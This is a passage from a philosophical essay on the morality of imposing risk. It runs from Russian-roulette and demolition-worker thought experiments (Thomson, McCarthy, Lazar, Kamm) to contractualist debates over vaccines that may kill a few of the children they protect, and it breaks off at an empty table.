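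Rowe objects that on Oberdiek's account a risk exists only in the mind of the person who imposes it, and one person's belief cannot make another person's path unsafe. This objection seems hasty, because Oberdiek's standard is a reasonable person's evidence, and on the train that evidence includes a real bullet and a real cylinder.

The fact that Ines never found out does not refute Oberdiek either, because people can lose options without noticing. John Locke imagined a man who is carried into a locked room while fast asleep. He wakes up in good company and is glad to stay. He cannot leave, although he never learns that the door is locked.

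But Locke's man could not have opened the door if he had tried, whereas Ines was fine where she was and would have been fine if she had turned over or gone to get a glass of water. The gunman might have taken an option away from her, but he didn't. Oberdiek could reply that an option is not safe if you survive it only by luck. That is a natural use of "safe", but then saying that Ines lost a safe option just means that she was at risk, and it remains unclear why this was bad for her autonomy.

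His account also requires that people have enough options, and a second of danger while someone sleeps hardly leaves her with too few. The account is more convincing for lasting dangers. If an army buries mines in the fields around a village, the villagers have fewer options even if nobody ever steps on a mine.

### A right not to be put at risk

Perhaps Ines has a complaint even though nothing bad happened to her. In *The Realm of Rights*, Thomson (1990) considers almost the same case, in which she plays Russian roulette on a man called Smith, who never finds out. She sees no reason to think that she harmed him. People may well prefer a bruise to a small chance of death, but that doesn't make the chance of death a harm.

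Thomson thinks that people have a claim against others not to cause them harm, which she calls the Harm Thesis. She is much less sure about the Risk Thesis, that people have a claim against others not to impose risks of harm on them. Her doubts come from a different case, in which a man clearing his land throws a log onto the highway. A neighbour who walks to work that way sees the log and steps round it. Two others use the road now and then. A fourth is in Hong Kong, but he could have changed his plans, flown home and tripped over it. Thomson would rather not say that the man infringed a claim of everyone in the universe who might have tripped over the log. She also doubts that limiting the thesis to high risks can save it. Someone who trips might get a bruise, a broken arm or a broken neck, so there is no single harm that the man risked, and therefore no single risk whose size we could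 measure.

But Thomson does think it was wrong to play roulette on Smith. It imposed a high risk of harm on him, and nothing in the circumstances made that permissible. She doesn't need to say that Smith had a claim against it.

This explanation fits awkwardly with how Thomson uses "ought". In another of her examples, a man comes home at nine and flips the switch in his hallway, as he does every evening. Through a freakish series of coincidences, this sends a flash of electricity into the house next door and badly burns his neighbour. Thomson says he ought not to have flipped the switch, because doing so was in fact going to burn someone, whatever he knew. But the man on the train pulled the trigger on an empty chamber, so he was in fact going to hurt nobody. To say he acted wrongly because of the one-in-six risk, Thomson has to judge that risk by his evidence, or as it stood before the cylinder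 stopped.

McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, defends the Risk Thesis against Thomson. To the worry that it would forbid nearly everything, he replies that when a risk is very small, a very small good is enough to justify infringing the right. We can calculate the size of a risk by multiplying each possible harm by its probability and adding the results. A 0.1 chance of a ten-unit harm together with a separate 0.1 chance of a twenty-unit harm comes to 1 + 2 = 3 units, the same as a 0.1 chance of a thirty-unit harm. This assumes that we can measure broken arms and broken necks on one scale, which is not easy. But the revolver raises neither of Thomson's problems, because it threatens one person with one harm and everybody can work out the odds. So her doubts are much better reasons to reject a right against every risk than to deny that Ines had a claim.

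One of McCarthy's arguments for the right is that it explains when people may use force. A passenger who sees the gun may do something fairly violent to stop the man, and McCarthy thinks such force is permissible only against someone who is about to infringe a right. This doesn't settle the matter, because for all the passenger knows, she is stopping a killing, and Thomson already accepts a claim against being killed.

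Consent is better evidence. If Ines had freely agreed to the game, the man might still be a fool, but he wouldn't be wronging her. Thomson could say that consent is one of the circumstances that can make imposing a risk permissible. But the consent would have to be Ines's own. The conductor couldn't give it for her, and neither could the other passengers, even unanimously. We would expect this if the man needed permission that was hers to give.

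McCarthy goes further and drops the Harm Thesis as a separate right. He thinks a right against risk already covers knowingly killing someone, because that is just imposing a risk of death with a probability of one. On this view, the man infringed the same right of Ines and Tomas, and to the same degree, since the odds were the same. Only the compensation he owes them afterwards differs. McCarthy thinks that people who impose risks should usually owe full compensation if the harm occurs and nothing if it doesn't. He argues that bearing a risk doesn't worsen someone's prospects if they are guaranteed such compensation. This works well for a dented car, but not for death. No payment would leave Tomas as well off as if he had lived, so a guarantee would not have made up for the risk to Ines either. It is also hard to believe that Tomas has no complaint about his death beyond the one that Ines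 shares.

Arthur Ripstein, a legal philosopher who follows Kant, takes nearly the opposite view, that only actual interference with a person or her property wrongs her, whether or not it does any harm. If a stranger lets himself into your house, naps in your bed and leaves no trace, he has wronged you by using what is yours without asking. The man on the train never touched Ines or anything she owned, so on this view she has no grievance, though the police may have good reasons to stop such games.

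Ripstein's view explains why Tomas's complaint goes beyond Ines's, but its claim that she has no complaint at all is less convincing. The nap wrongs you because you have the right to decide who sleeps in your bed, and Ines seems to have at least as much right to decide whether anyone may stake her life on the spin of a cylinder. Ripstein could answer that the man used only his own gun, but he also used Ines as the target for his game.

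Rowe mentions a third possibility, from Rahul Kumar's *Risking and Wronging* (2015). On a contractualist account, you wrong a person when you fail to treat her as someone to whom you owe a justification. The man could not have justified his game to Ines, and he didn't think he had to. This explains her complaint without assuming that she was harmed or touched, or that she knew about the game.

### Nagel's choice

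Kumar's idea of standing is close to what Kamm calls status. Applying Kamm's account to a gun that doesn't fire is a further step, but part of it is easy. The man disregarded Tomas's status by killing him but did not lower it, so he can't have lowered Ines's by exposing her to a one-in-six chance of death.

Thomas Nagel relies on the same distinction in *Equality and Partiality* (1991), where he argues that the state may not murder innocent people even to reduce the total number of murders. In a passage quoted in the Mises Institute's *Nagel on Libertarianism and Other Things*, he says that if he had to choose, he would accept a significantly higher chance of being murdered rather than have his right not to be murdered abolished. He says the status of having this right may be abstract but is "vitally important", and that a society that recognizes it provides an enormous good apart from the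 consequences.

It is unclear how much danger he would accept. If someone played the train game on him once a year, he would more likely than not be dead within four years, since (5/6)⁴ is about 0.48, and few people would accept that risk for a status. But his point requires only that he would accept some extra danger.

The choice has two conflicting implications for Ines. If Nagel can keep his status while his chance of being murdered goes up, then being in danger is different from having a low status. Someone might conclude that people who care about status have little reason to object to risk.

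But suppose it were permissible to play the game on sleeping strangers. One game in six ends in a death, so strangers would be allowed to kill you for fun as long as they left it to chance. By Kamm's reasoning about the bridge, this permission would lower everyone's status, including that of people whom nobody ever aims at. Imagine one country where the game is wrong but people play it twelve times a year, and another where it is permissible but people play it only six times a year. On average, two sleepers die each year in the first country and one in the second. The second country is safer, but anyone who agrees with Nagel about murder should probably prefer to live in the first.

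We permit driving, which also kills some of the people it endangers, and most of us don't feel degraded by living among drivers. Whether a permission to endanger people feels degrading seems to depend on the purpose for which others may put you in danger and how they involve you in it.

The permission in the example of the two countries covers games that end in death, so it may lower people's status only because it is partly a permission to kill. To isolate the risk, we need an odder rule that lets you pull the trigger only if the chamber is in fact empty. Under this rule, nobody may ever kill a sleeper. The man still has every reason not to play, since he can't tell which chamber is which. But if he plays and the gun doesn't fire, he has done nothing impermissible, and Ines has no complaint.

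Kamm defines inviolability in terms of harm, and the click harms nobody, so we can't tell from her definition whether this rule gives Ines a lower status than a rule that also forbids the click. To answer that, we have to add that a person's status includes authority over the dangers others expose her to, as well as over the harm they do to her. This is a natural addition given Quinn's idea that people have primary say over their own bodies, and given that only Ines could have consented to the game. But someone could accept everything Kamm says about the man on the bridge and still reject this addition.

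### Disregard without invasion or loss

If we do make it, we can say that the man disregarded Ines's status. One of McCarthy's examples helps show what this disregard consists in. Every Sunday McCarthy drives in the country for pleasure, which exposes Jones, who lives near the road, to a one-in-a-million risk of death. That is clearly permissible. Now suppose McCarthy would get the same pleasure from playing Russian roulette on Jones with a revolver that has a million chambers. The risk and the benefit are the same, but many people think this would be wrong.

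McCarthy suggests they are responding to his intentions. The driver foresees the risk to Jones, but it is not part of his reason for driving. The roulette player needn't want Jones to die, but he wants Jones to be in danger, because otherwise there is no game. This seems right, and it means the odds are only part of what made the act on the train wrong.

Real danger is neither necessary nor sufficient for disregard. Rowe's case of the blank shows that it isn't necessary. In Thomson's second version of the light switch story, the flash misses the neighbour. The man who flipped the switch still put his neighbour in serious danger, and Thomson thinks he might shudder about it for years. But he had no way of knowing about the danger, and he didn't treat his neighbour's life as if it didn't matter. So whether someone disregards a person depends on his evidence and what he does in light of it,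 not on the objective probability of harm.

Killing usually combines this disregard with an invasion of the victim's body and the loss of their life, but the examples above show that these can occur separately.

| | Disregard | Invasion | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomas, whom the man shoots | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ines, when the gun clicks | Yes | No | No |
| You, when a stranger naps in your bed | Yes | Yes, of your property | No |
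| The neighbour whom the light switch burns | No | No | Yes |

Thomson reserves the term "bodily intrusion" for more direct causes, such as hitting someone with a log. She does not apply it to the last row, even though electricity burned the neighbour's body, because the harm came about through a string of coincidences.

Almost everyone believes Tomas has more to complain about than Ines, which would be false if disregard were all that made killing wrong. The large man on the bridge would suffer all three if you pushed him, and people are responding to all three together when they judge that you may not push him even to stop five murders. So we can't assume that disregard alone would support an equally strict constraint.

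## The demolition worker and one death at different probabilities

Ines and Tomas faced the same odds but had different outcomes. To see what difference the odds make on their own, we need cases in which the victim always dies and only the odds change. *Risky Killing* (Lazar 2017) describes three. In each, a demolition worker called Allie blows up a building to clear a site for development and kills Bruce, who was trapped inside through no fault of his own.

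In the first case, someone has checked the building and there is no noise or movement. Allie knows that the probability of anyone being inside is 0.01. In the second, she hears a voice. It could be a television, but it probably isn't, and she puts the probability that someone is inside at 0.8. In the third, she is certain that Bruce is there.

Most of us think worse of Allie in the third case than in the first. One explanation is that she is more to blame. Another is that, given what she believed, her act was wrong in the later cases but not in the first. People who give either explanation usually add that, in light of all the facts, the killings were equally bad, because each violated Bruce's right to life.

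Lazar disagrees. He thinks "all the facts" include how likely it was, from Allie's point of view, that she would kill somebody. His principle, Risky Killing, is that killing an innocent person is objectively worse, other things being equal, the more likely the act was to kill an innocent person. By "worse" he means that a weightier moral reason counts against the act itself, apart from its consequences. Other reasons can still outweigh that reason.

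### What Allie's choice implies about Bruce's life

Lazar's first argument is about respect. In the third case, Allie must be indifferent to Bruce's right to life or deny that he has one. Lazar says she hesitates no more over his death than over the deaths of the insects in the building.

In the other two cases, we can infer something about Allie's values from her gamble. Let B be the commercial benefit of clearing the site, V the value of not killing an innocent person, and *p* the probability that someone is inside. Allie gets B for certain and risks losing V with probability *p*. If she goes ahead, she must think B is at least *p* × V, so she values not killing at no more than B ÷ *p*. Lazar calculates this limit for 0.8 and 0.01, and the same division gives the other two rows below. The figures in the last column are for a B of £50,000.

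| Probability that someone is inside | Most that Allie can value not killing | If B is £50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | £50,000 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 × B | £62,500 |
| 0.01 | 100 × B | £5 million |
| One in a million | 1,000,000 × B | £50 billion |

These figures are upper limits on the value Allie places on Bruce's life. In the top two rows, the limit is so low that she can't be giving his life anything like its proper weight. In the bottom row, it is so high that it rules out almost nothing. A demolition worker who would give up a billion pounds rather than kill a stranger would press the plunger at one in a million, and so would one who doesn't care about strangers at all. At that probability, pressing it is no longer evidence that Allie lacks respect for the people she might kill, though it doesn't show that she respects them either.

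Lazar says that Allie's act expresses disrespect in rough proportion to the probability of death, but the inequality supports a threshold instead. If proper respect requires her to value not killing at least 10,000 times as much as this profit, going ahead shows that she values it too little when the probability is above one in 10,000, but not when it is lower. Doubling the profit would double the threshold, so the inference depends as much on what Allie stands to gain as on the probability.

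Allie might bitterly regret Bruce's death, or think she is sending him to heaven. Lazar replies that disrespect doesn't require ill will, and that people can be wrong about their own attitudes. If Allie goes ahead, she is too indifferent to Bruce's standing, whatever she feels about his death.

It is harder to say whose probability matters. Lazar uses Allie's own sincere and sane degree of belief, because the argument infers her attitude from her choice. He imagines that she is in central London, nowhere near the zoo, when she hears what any normal person would take for a human cry and sincerely decides that it is a bushbaby. On his view, her mistake is stupid, but she shows Bruce no more disrespect than in the first case. That seems too generous, because anyone who took killing seriously would go and look before acting on such a belief. Lazar's earlier version in his book *Sparing Civilians*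 (2015), quoted in Benbaji's *The Lesser Evil Dilemma for Sparing Civilians* (2018), looks better on this point. It starts from the killer's evidence, and a mistake explained by negligence doesn't excuse her.

Lazar is also unsure whether to count the risk to Bruce or the risk to anybody. If Bruce is one of ten people who are equally likely to be the person inside, a 0.8 probability that Allie will kill someone means only a 0.08 probability that she will kill Bruce. Lazar thinks she wrongs him just as seriously as if he were the only candidate, and suggests that Bruce complains on behalf of everyone who could have been in his position. Benbaji thinks that an argument about attitudes to concrete individuals should be based on the risk to each of them. But then Allie could make the killing less disrespectful just by increasing the number of possible victims, which is hard to believe.

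### Security as more than staying safe

Lazar's second argument borrows the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea that some goods are robust, meaning that you have them only if you would keep some simpler good in a range of other circumstances. If someone supports you now but would stop if you lost your money, you have their support but not their friendship.

Lazar thinks that security is a robust good. You are secure if you avoid wrongful harm and would also have avoided it without good luck. Security helps people plan and gives them peace of mind, but he thinks it matters apart from those benefits, for two reasons. The more you depend on luck, the less control you have over your life. Security also often depends on other people's concern for you, which is good to have even if you never need it.

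By going ahead when the probability of killing Bruce is 0.8, Allie shows that she is ready to do so at any probability up to 0.8, whereas going ahead at 0.01 shows only that she is ready to do so at probabilities up to 0.01. So she makes Bruce's survival depend much more on luck when she goes ahead at 0.8. His death does not cancel this complaint. If Allie exposed another man, Charlie, to the same risk at the same time and he survived, she would have damaged both men's security but violated only Bruce's right to life. On this account, Tomas would share Ines's complaint about the revolver and also have his own complaint about being shot.

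The difficulty is that an act can reveal a disposition without creating it. Lazar considers a version of the first case in which Allie acts on a probability of 0.01 but would also have gone ahead at 0.8. He is inclined to count only the readiness her act commits her to, though he is open to persuasion. He compares her to a racist who assaults somebody because he is drunk and looking for a fight. The man's racism may dismay the victim, but it isn't part of the victim's complaint about this assault.

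The comparison works for judging an assault, but it fits badly with the idea of a robust good. If security depends on what other people would do, this Allie makes Bruce just as insecure as the Allie who acts at a probability of 0.8, and she did so before she touched the plunger. Similarly, a friendship that wouldn't survive bankruptcy is already lacking something while both friends have money. It is then unclear why pressing the plunger at higher odds harms Bruce further rather than just revealing how insecure he already was.

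### Whether the odds affect only blame

A sceptic can accept all of this as a description of Allie but deny that we learn anything from it about what she did to Bruce. On this view, killers who impose higher risks deserve more blame, but the killings are equally wrong.

The first of Lazar's three replies is that undermining Bruce's security harms him, so this harm must matter for judging the act. This reply is only as strong as the argument from security.

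The second is that someone can be blameless for a wrong, or blameworthy without having wronged anyone. Suppose someone secretly drugs Allie, the drug makes her reckless, and she demolishes the building when the probability of a death is 0.8. Lazar thinks that she is probably blameless but that her act is as disrespectful as ever. However, he inferred her attitudes from her choices on the assumption that nobody had manipulated her perception and that her desires were her own, so it's doubtful that the inference still holds once she has been drugged. In another of his examples, Allie believes that the probability is 0.8, but the building is empty and nobody had any prospect of being there. She is blameworthy, although she has wronged nobody. The sceptic can agree, since an example of blame without a wrong doesn't show that higher odds make a wrong worse.

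The third reply is more effective. If Allie knows that one of two options would disrespect Bruce more, she has a reason to choose the less disrespectful one. A sceptic who accepts that reason but classifies it as a matter of blame disagrees only about terminology.

The sceptic could answer that Allie has reason to prefer the safer option only because it is less likely to kill someone. But Risky Killing can also change what she may do. Lazar extends it to cases in which the killer is unsure whether the victim is innocent. A gunman is firing at a rally, and Allie kills a man on a roof who was actually holding a long-lens camera. Lazar thinks this is less bad if she was 99 per cent sure that he was the gunman than if she was 20 per cent sure.

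To illustrate, he gives the intentional killing of an innocent person a value of −100 if the killer was certain that the victim was innocent, and −50 if she was certain that he was a legitimate target. If the odds are even, killing an innocent person counts as −75. The expected disvalue of shooting is then 0.5 × 75 = 37.5, compared with 0.5 × 100 = 50 if the odds don't affect how bad the killing is. An aim worth 40 would justify the shot on the first calculation but not on the second.

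So the principle can make killing easier to justify. Lazar welcomes this, because he fears that a near-absolute ban on intentionally killing the innocent would rule out most self-defence and war, where people rarely know for certain whether the person they are shooting is innocent. But the principle only weakens the reason against killing. In his example, half of that reason remains even when the killer was certain that her victim was a legitimate target.

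### Killing on purpose

Derek Parfit denied that the odds make any difference to the wrongness of a murder. Lazar replies with a case in which Allie loads a revolver that has a thousand chambers, spins the cylinder, pulls the trigger and kills Bruce. Surely, he argues, she wrongs Bruce more gravely if she loaded 999 bullets than if she loaded one. If our intuition about this is weak, he thinks, it is because a malevolent intention dominates our judgment.

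Tadros (2018), in *The Moral Distinction Between Combatants and Noncombatants*, thinks the probability of a death matters when the death is a side effect, but not usually when it is intended. Someone who drives home to watch the football can point out that he probably wouldn't hit anyone, and the smaller the chance, the better his defence. A sniper can't defend himself by saying that he would probably miss, because he was trying to hit his target, and courts don't reduce a murderer's sentence because his shot was unlikely to hit.

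Tadros allows exceptions. If a gangster threatens to hurt you unless you try your hardest to kill someone, you can try while hoping to fail, and your incompetence counts in your favour.

This suggests another explanation of Lazar's revolver case, which is that the number of bullets changes our view of what Allie is trying to do. Someone who loads one of a thousand chambers is probably playing a game and may not want the gun to fire, whereas someone who loads 999 almost certainly wants Bruce dead. If Allie wanted him dead but could find only one bullet, it is much less obvious that she wronged him less than if she had loaded 999.

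According to Tadros, the odds matter in the side-effect cases because the driver's reason for driving has to be weighed against the danger. That is an ordinary way to assess driving, but Kamm appeals to inviolability instead to explain why you may not push the man off the bridge.

### Degrees of disrespect and inviolability

Kamm's inviolability also comes in degrees, but its degrees measure what others may do to a person, whereas Lazar's measure how badly a particular act treats someone. Bruce's status could be the same in all three cases even if Allie disregards it more gravely in some than in others. We might therefore hope to use inviolability to determine what respect requires, and Lazar's arithmetic to measure how far an act falls short.

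The bridge case is a good test of this arithmetic because the man's death is certain, so *p* is 1. Pushing him prevents five murders. If you value not killing him exactly as much as preventing each of those murders, B is 5 × V, which is more than V. Pushing him is therefore compatible with valuing his life as highly as anyone else's. By this arithmetic the push shows no disrespect, even though it is the very act that inviolability is supposed to forbid.

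The same problem affects Lazar's claim about justified killings. He imagines that the building is about to collapse onto a school and kill scores of children, so Allie may demolish it even if she knows Bruce is inside. He insists that she still disrespects Bruce, and that the children's lives outweigh this reason against demolishing the building without cancelling it. Even if they did cancel it, he adds, the disrespect would have helped to determine how many lives had to be at stake. That may be right, but it doesn't follow from the inequality, since someone who values Bruce as much as each child would also demolish the building.

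Lazar could reply that V is the value of not killing, and that Allie should give this more weight than saving a life. Suppose that she may kill one person only to save at least a hundred. Pushing the man to save five would then show that she gives V too little weight. But the factor of a hundred now expresses his inviolability, and it has to come from Kamm's theory or some other source. The required benefit also still shrinks in proportion to the risk. Allie may not kill the man to save ninety-nine people, but she may expose him to a 0.01 risk of death to save one. If the risk is one in a million, a one-in-10,000 chance of saving a life is enough. This is a constraint in the loose sense at every level of risk, much like Portmore's rule, but it works by weighing killing against saving, with extra weight on not killing.

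A second difference is that B is a total, so a new shopping centre that gave a moment's pleasure to enough people could in principle match the value of Bruce's life. Thomson's one-at-a-time comparison of losses, which Kamm cited to Voorhoeve, rules this out, because no single shopper would lose anything comparable to what Bruce loses. A test that used the largest individual benefit instead of the total would be closer to inviolability, but we would still have to decide whether to compare that benefit with Bruce's death or with his small chance of death. Comparing it with his death would forbid almost any dangerous activity. If we used the small chance instead, we would again be weighing benefits against risks.

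Benbaji makes a related criticism about war. International law forbids armies to target civilians almost regardless of how many lives that would save. In one of his examples, a bomber can save 1,000 innocent people by killing 600 soldiers, each with a 50 per cent chance of being innocent. In another, a bomber can save as many by killing 400 civilians, each with a 75 per cent chance of being innocent. About 300 of the people killed are innocent in either case. Killing each civilian is riskier in Lazar's sense, but fewer people die, and Benbaji argues that the number of deaths matters more than riskiness. So if killing the soldiers is permissible, killing the civilians is too.

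In *Strengthening moral distinction*, his reply to critics, Lazar (2018) argues that the wrongness of killing someone who may be innocent increases faster than the probability of their innocence. If it increases steeply enough, saving 1,000 people might justify killing the soldiers but not the civilians. Saving 10,000 might still justify killing the civilians, though, so the argument raises the number of people who must be saved to justify killing them but doesn't make the ban hold regardless of that number.

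The argument from security is even further from Kamm's. Security is a condition that people can gain or lose, like freedom in Bruns's example of the locked room. If Allie endangered one person to stop five colleagues from each endangering a different person, she would leave more people secure. A concern for security would count in favour of endangering the one, unless she also had a special reason not to undermine security herself.

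In *The Coptown Case*, Binder (2015) uses problems about punishing people under uncertainty to argue that deontologists can't avoid trade-offs, and denies that inviolability gives people any more dignity than utilitarians do by counting their welfare. The first claim looks right about Lazar's graded respect. The second goes too far, because someone whom nobody may kill to save ninety-nine others has a protection that utilitarians don't offer. When the chance of death is one in a million, though, that protection no longer rules out the act. It only makes the act a hundred times harder to justify, and a fairly small benefit may be enough.

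## A vaccine that may kill a few of the children it protects

People let a dentist drill a tooth today to avoid a worse toothache next month. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) argues that a society can't justify sacrificing some people for the larger benefit of others in the same way. The dentist's patient will enjoy the benefit herself, but there is no social entity that suffers the loss and later enjoys the gain. There are only "different individual people, with their own individual lives". If you use one of them for the benefit of the others, they gain and he loses, and talk of an overall social good hides this. He gets nothing that makes up for his sacrifice, and "his is the only life he has".

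In an essay reprinted in *Reading Nozick* (1981), Thomas Nagel replied that nobody needs "the silly idea of a social entity" to weigh one person's loss against other people's gains. They need only believe, as most people do, that it is worse for ten people to suffer a harm than for one. Nagel is right that such weighing makes sense. But the man on the bridge can agree that five deaths are worse than one and still object that if you push him, he loses his life and only other people benefit.

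That complaint is harder to make when everyone who might be harmed also benefits. Suppose a disease threatens a million children and has a one-in-1,000 chance of killing each of them. A vaccine removes that risk but has a one-in-a-million chance of killing each child who takes it. We should expect 1,000 deaths if no child is vaccinated and one if they all are. If the children's risks from the vaccine are independent, the chance that it kills nobody is 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 37 per cent, so there is about a 63 per cent chance that it kills at least one child.

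Suppose the vaccine kills a girl called Maya, who would almost certainly have survived without it. Her parents might say that the programme took her life and that other children got the benefit, but it is hard to see how anyone sacrificed her. When the nurse gave Maya the injection, it cut her risk of dying to a thousandth of what it had been. Someone who cared only about Maya, and knew only what the nurse knew, would have taken her to the clinic.

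### Prospects and outcomes

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism holds that an act is right if it follows from a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. As Rüger explains in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018), people may reject a principle only for personal reasons, so we can't add up many people's small complaints to outweigh one person's large one. In Scanlon's best-known example, a worker in a television transmitter room is suffering painful electric shocks, and we can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. We should free him, however many people are watching.

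It is less clear what counts as a complaint when we don't know who will suffer. James, in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012), describes a dilemma. If people's complaints depend on actual outcomes, the risks created by most public policy are hard to justify. If they depend only on expected outcomes, contractualism resembles the cost-benefit analysis it was supposed to replace.

In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) accepts the second option and argues for it with a different vaccine case. A virus will kill a million children unless we give them one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but permanently paralyses one leg in each. The second gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1 per cent chance of getting no protection and dying of the virus.

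On the ex post view, we should choose the first vaccine, which leaves a million children with a paralysed leg. If we choose the second, at least one child will almost certainly die, and that child has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. On the ex ante view, which Frick defends, we discount each complaint by how unlikely the harm is. A 0.1 per cent chance of death is easier to justify to a child than the certainty of a paralysed leg, so we should choose the second vaccine.

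Frick's main argument is that we can break the choice into a million choices about single children. Rüger illustrates it with a child called Ann. Suppose a healthy life is worth 10 to her, life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, and death is worth 0. The second vaccine has an expected value of 0.999 × 10 = 9.99, so anyone who cared only about Ann would choose it over the first vaccine, which guarantees 8. The same reasoning applies to every other child. Whatever happens, we can tell each of them that we acted in their best interest. Rüger calls this argument "very seductive" but rejects it.

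Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, tries to combine the two views. He judges complaints after the outcome, but he lets people object to the risks they lived under as well as the harms they suffered, as Tomas could complain about both the revolver and the bullet. If complaints about risk are weighty enough, this view can also favor the second vaccine. But then the certain paralysis counts twice against the first vaccine, as a harm and as a risk, and it isn't obvious why it should.

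The ex ante and ex post views can agree about Maya's vaccine. Some child will almost certainly die if we don't vaccinate, and one probably will if we do. Scanlon lets numbers break ties between equally strong complaints, so about a thousand deaths outweigh about one. But this assumes that killing a child is no harder to justify than failing to save one, which anybody who believes in a constraint on killing will deny. In Frick's case the virus kills the unlucky children, whereas Maya dies of the vaccine. If we judge ex post and think killing is much worse than letting die, her death looks like that of the man on the bridge, except that there are a thousand people on the track. Nozick doesn't tell us whether a thousand is enough to justify killing her, because, as Thomson complained, he leaves open whether constraints give way when they would lead to "catastrophic moral horror".

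The ex ante view better explains why we may vaccinate, because it doesn't depend on the benefit being enormous. If a more dangerous vaccine killed one child in 10,000, it would kill about a hundred children and save about a thousand. Saving ten children for each one killed is not so different from killing one person to save five. But each child would still be ten times safer with the vaccine than without it, and parents could reasonably choose it.

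### Identified and statistical victims

Frick also considers a vaccine that is certain to save 999,000 of the children unharmed and to fail for the other thousand, whom doctors can already name because of a known genetic peculiarity. These thousand are identified victims, while those the risky vaccine would fail to protect are statistical victims, because nobody can say in advance who they will be. We should expect a thousand deaths either way, but on Frick's view only the risky vaccine is justifiable to everyone. Rüger quotes Frick's distinction between cases where "we know that someone will die" and cases where "there is someone whom we know will die".

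Frick thinks this explains why we should usually give priority to identified people. In his example, Jones is trapped in a mine, and the money needed to rescue him could instead reduce a hundred future miners' risk of a fatal accident from 3 to 1 per cent. Improving the mine would save two lives on average, but no future miner has a complaint as strong as Jones's, so Frick thinks we should rescue him. He admits that this reasoning goes too far if there are enough future miners. With a thousand, the same money would save twenty lives on average. In such cases he appeals to other moral principles, such as a concern for people's wellbeing in general.

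The children's vaccine can produce an even larger imbalance. Suppose we can deliver it only through the reservoir, so either every child drinks it or none does. The night before its release, a laboratory discovers that it will certainly kill Maya and nobody else. We still expect one death with the vaccine and about a thousand without it. But Maya can now object to the release because it will certainly kill her, while every other child can object to cancelling it only because of a one-in-1,000 risk of death. On a strict ex ante view, we should cancel the release and let about a thousand children die. The same view would tell us to go ahead if we knew that the vaccine would kill one child but not which one.

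Rüger thinks it is a mistake to let so much depend on knowing who will die. He imagines a villain who has put twenty-six hostages in separate glass boxes, one made of ordinary glass and the rest of thicker glass. You must choose whether he shoots at the ordinary box, killing the hostage inside, or at the other twenty-five. The thicker glass will stop the bullets, but the debris will permanently disfigure everyone inside. If you don't choose, he will kill all the hostages. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists should agree that you must spare her.

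Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where. Rüger scores death at 0, disfigurement at 9.5 and full health at 10. If the villain shoots at the ordinary box, each hostage's expected score is 25/26 × 10 = 9.62. If he shoots at the others, it is 1/26 × 10 + 25/26 × 9.5 = 9.52. So on the ex ante view, you should let him kill whoever is in the ordinary box. If there were only fifteen other hostages, sparing that person would give everyone the higher expected score. Whether someone dies therefore depends on how many others face a fairly minor injury, which is what contractualists wanted to avoid.

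Frick could answer that every hostage would ask you to make this choice, whereas the worker in the transmitter room would never ask you to let the match continue. That difference is important, but it exists only because the hostages don't know where they are. One of them is already in the ordinary box, and her real interests conflict with everyone else's.

Otsuka (2015), in *Risking life and limb*, argues that we shouldn't discount a complaint just because we can't identify the person who has it. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, discusses three of Otsuka's cases. In each, a government can avert a disaster either by causing a Florida man called Bob Johnson to lose a leg or by endangering forty million Californians.

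- In Dust, the second option kills exactly one Californian, who has a rare genetic predisposition. Nobody knows who it is.
- In Wheel, a giant roulette wheel kills exactly one Californian, and which one is a matter of pure chance.
- In Guns, a separate gun points at each Californian and has an independent one-in-forty-million chance of firing. On average it kills one person, and there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one person dies, just as with the children's vaccine.

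Otsuka thinks Bob should lose his leg in both Dust and Wheel. Although each named Californian faces only a tiny risk, somebody will die. This differs from adding up the viewers' annoyance at missing part of a football match, because no single viewer suffers the total.

Lazar holds that Allie wrongs Bruce just as seriously when he is one of ten possible victims. By that standard too, our objection to the vaccine should rest on the 63 per cent chance of killing some child, not the one-in-a-million chance of killing Maya. Preventing a thousand expected deaths could still outweigh that objection. But suppose a million nurses each vaccinate one child. None of them disrespects the child she vaccinates, and it is hard to see how a single nurse who gave all the injections would disrespect anyone either.

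Steuwer disagrees with both Frick and Otsuka. He thinks the Californian in Dust has a full complaint, because the dust is certain to kill that particular person, whether or not we know who it is. In Wheel, no particular person faces certain death before the wheel spins, so he thinks the government may use it. He supports his view with the example of a doctor who must give the same treatment to two unconscious patients, Deborah and Eric. One has disease *x* and the other has *y*, but she doesn't know which has which. Any treatment that is better for one disease and worse for the other will benefit one patient at the other's expense. The doctor would deceive herself if she thought there was no conflict between them, even though their prospects seem identical.

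On Steuwer's view, it matters why the vaccine killed Maya. If she was born with a gene that made it lethal, the injection was never in her interest, and she had a full complaint against it. If her death was pure chance, her complaint was only about a tiny risk. He is right that ignorance can hide a conflict of interests. But the gene would not make the nurse's decision worse, because neither she nor Maya's parents could have known about it. The disease might also depend on genes, in which case about a thousand other children would have full complaints against going without the vaccine.

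Steuwer also raises a problem for people who judge ex post. In his case Gas, there is a one-in-forty-million chance that every Californian dies, and otherwise nobody is hurt. The expected number of deaths is still one. In Guns, we might discount the complaint of whoever ends up worst off by the 37 per cent chance that nobody dies, which leaves a strong complaint. The same discount leaves almost no complaint in Gas, because the chance that anyone dies is only one in forty million. So the ex post view would forbid Guns but might permit Gas, even though each person's death is just as bad for them when everyone else dies too.

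### When the risk and the benefit fall on different children

In the original vaccine case, each child who faced the danger also got the protection. Many dangerous activities don't protect everyone they endanger, and whether advanced AI does is open to dispute. Suppose the disease kills only babies, who are too young for the vaccine. There are a million babies, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of dying, and we can protect them by vaccinating older children, who carry the disease but never fall ill. If the vaccine kills an older boy called Daniel, his parents can repeat everything Nozick said, because the programme did nothing for Daniel's safety and killed him in the course of protecting other children.

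The strength of this complaint depends on how we spread the risk. On average, each version in the table prevents a thousand deaths and causes one, and each has about a 63 per cent chance of killing at least one child.

| Who takes the vaccine | Each recipient's risk of dying from it | Risk that each recipient escapes |
|---|---|---|
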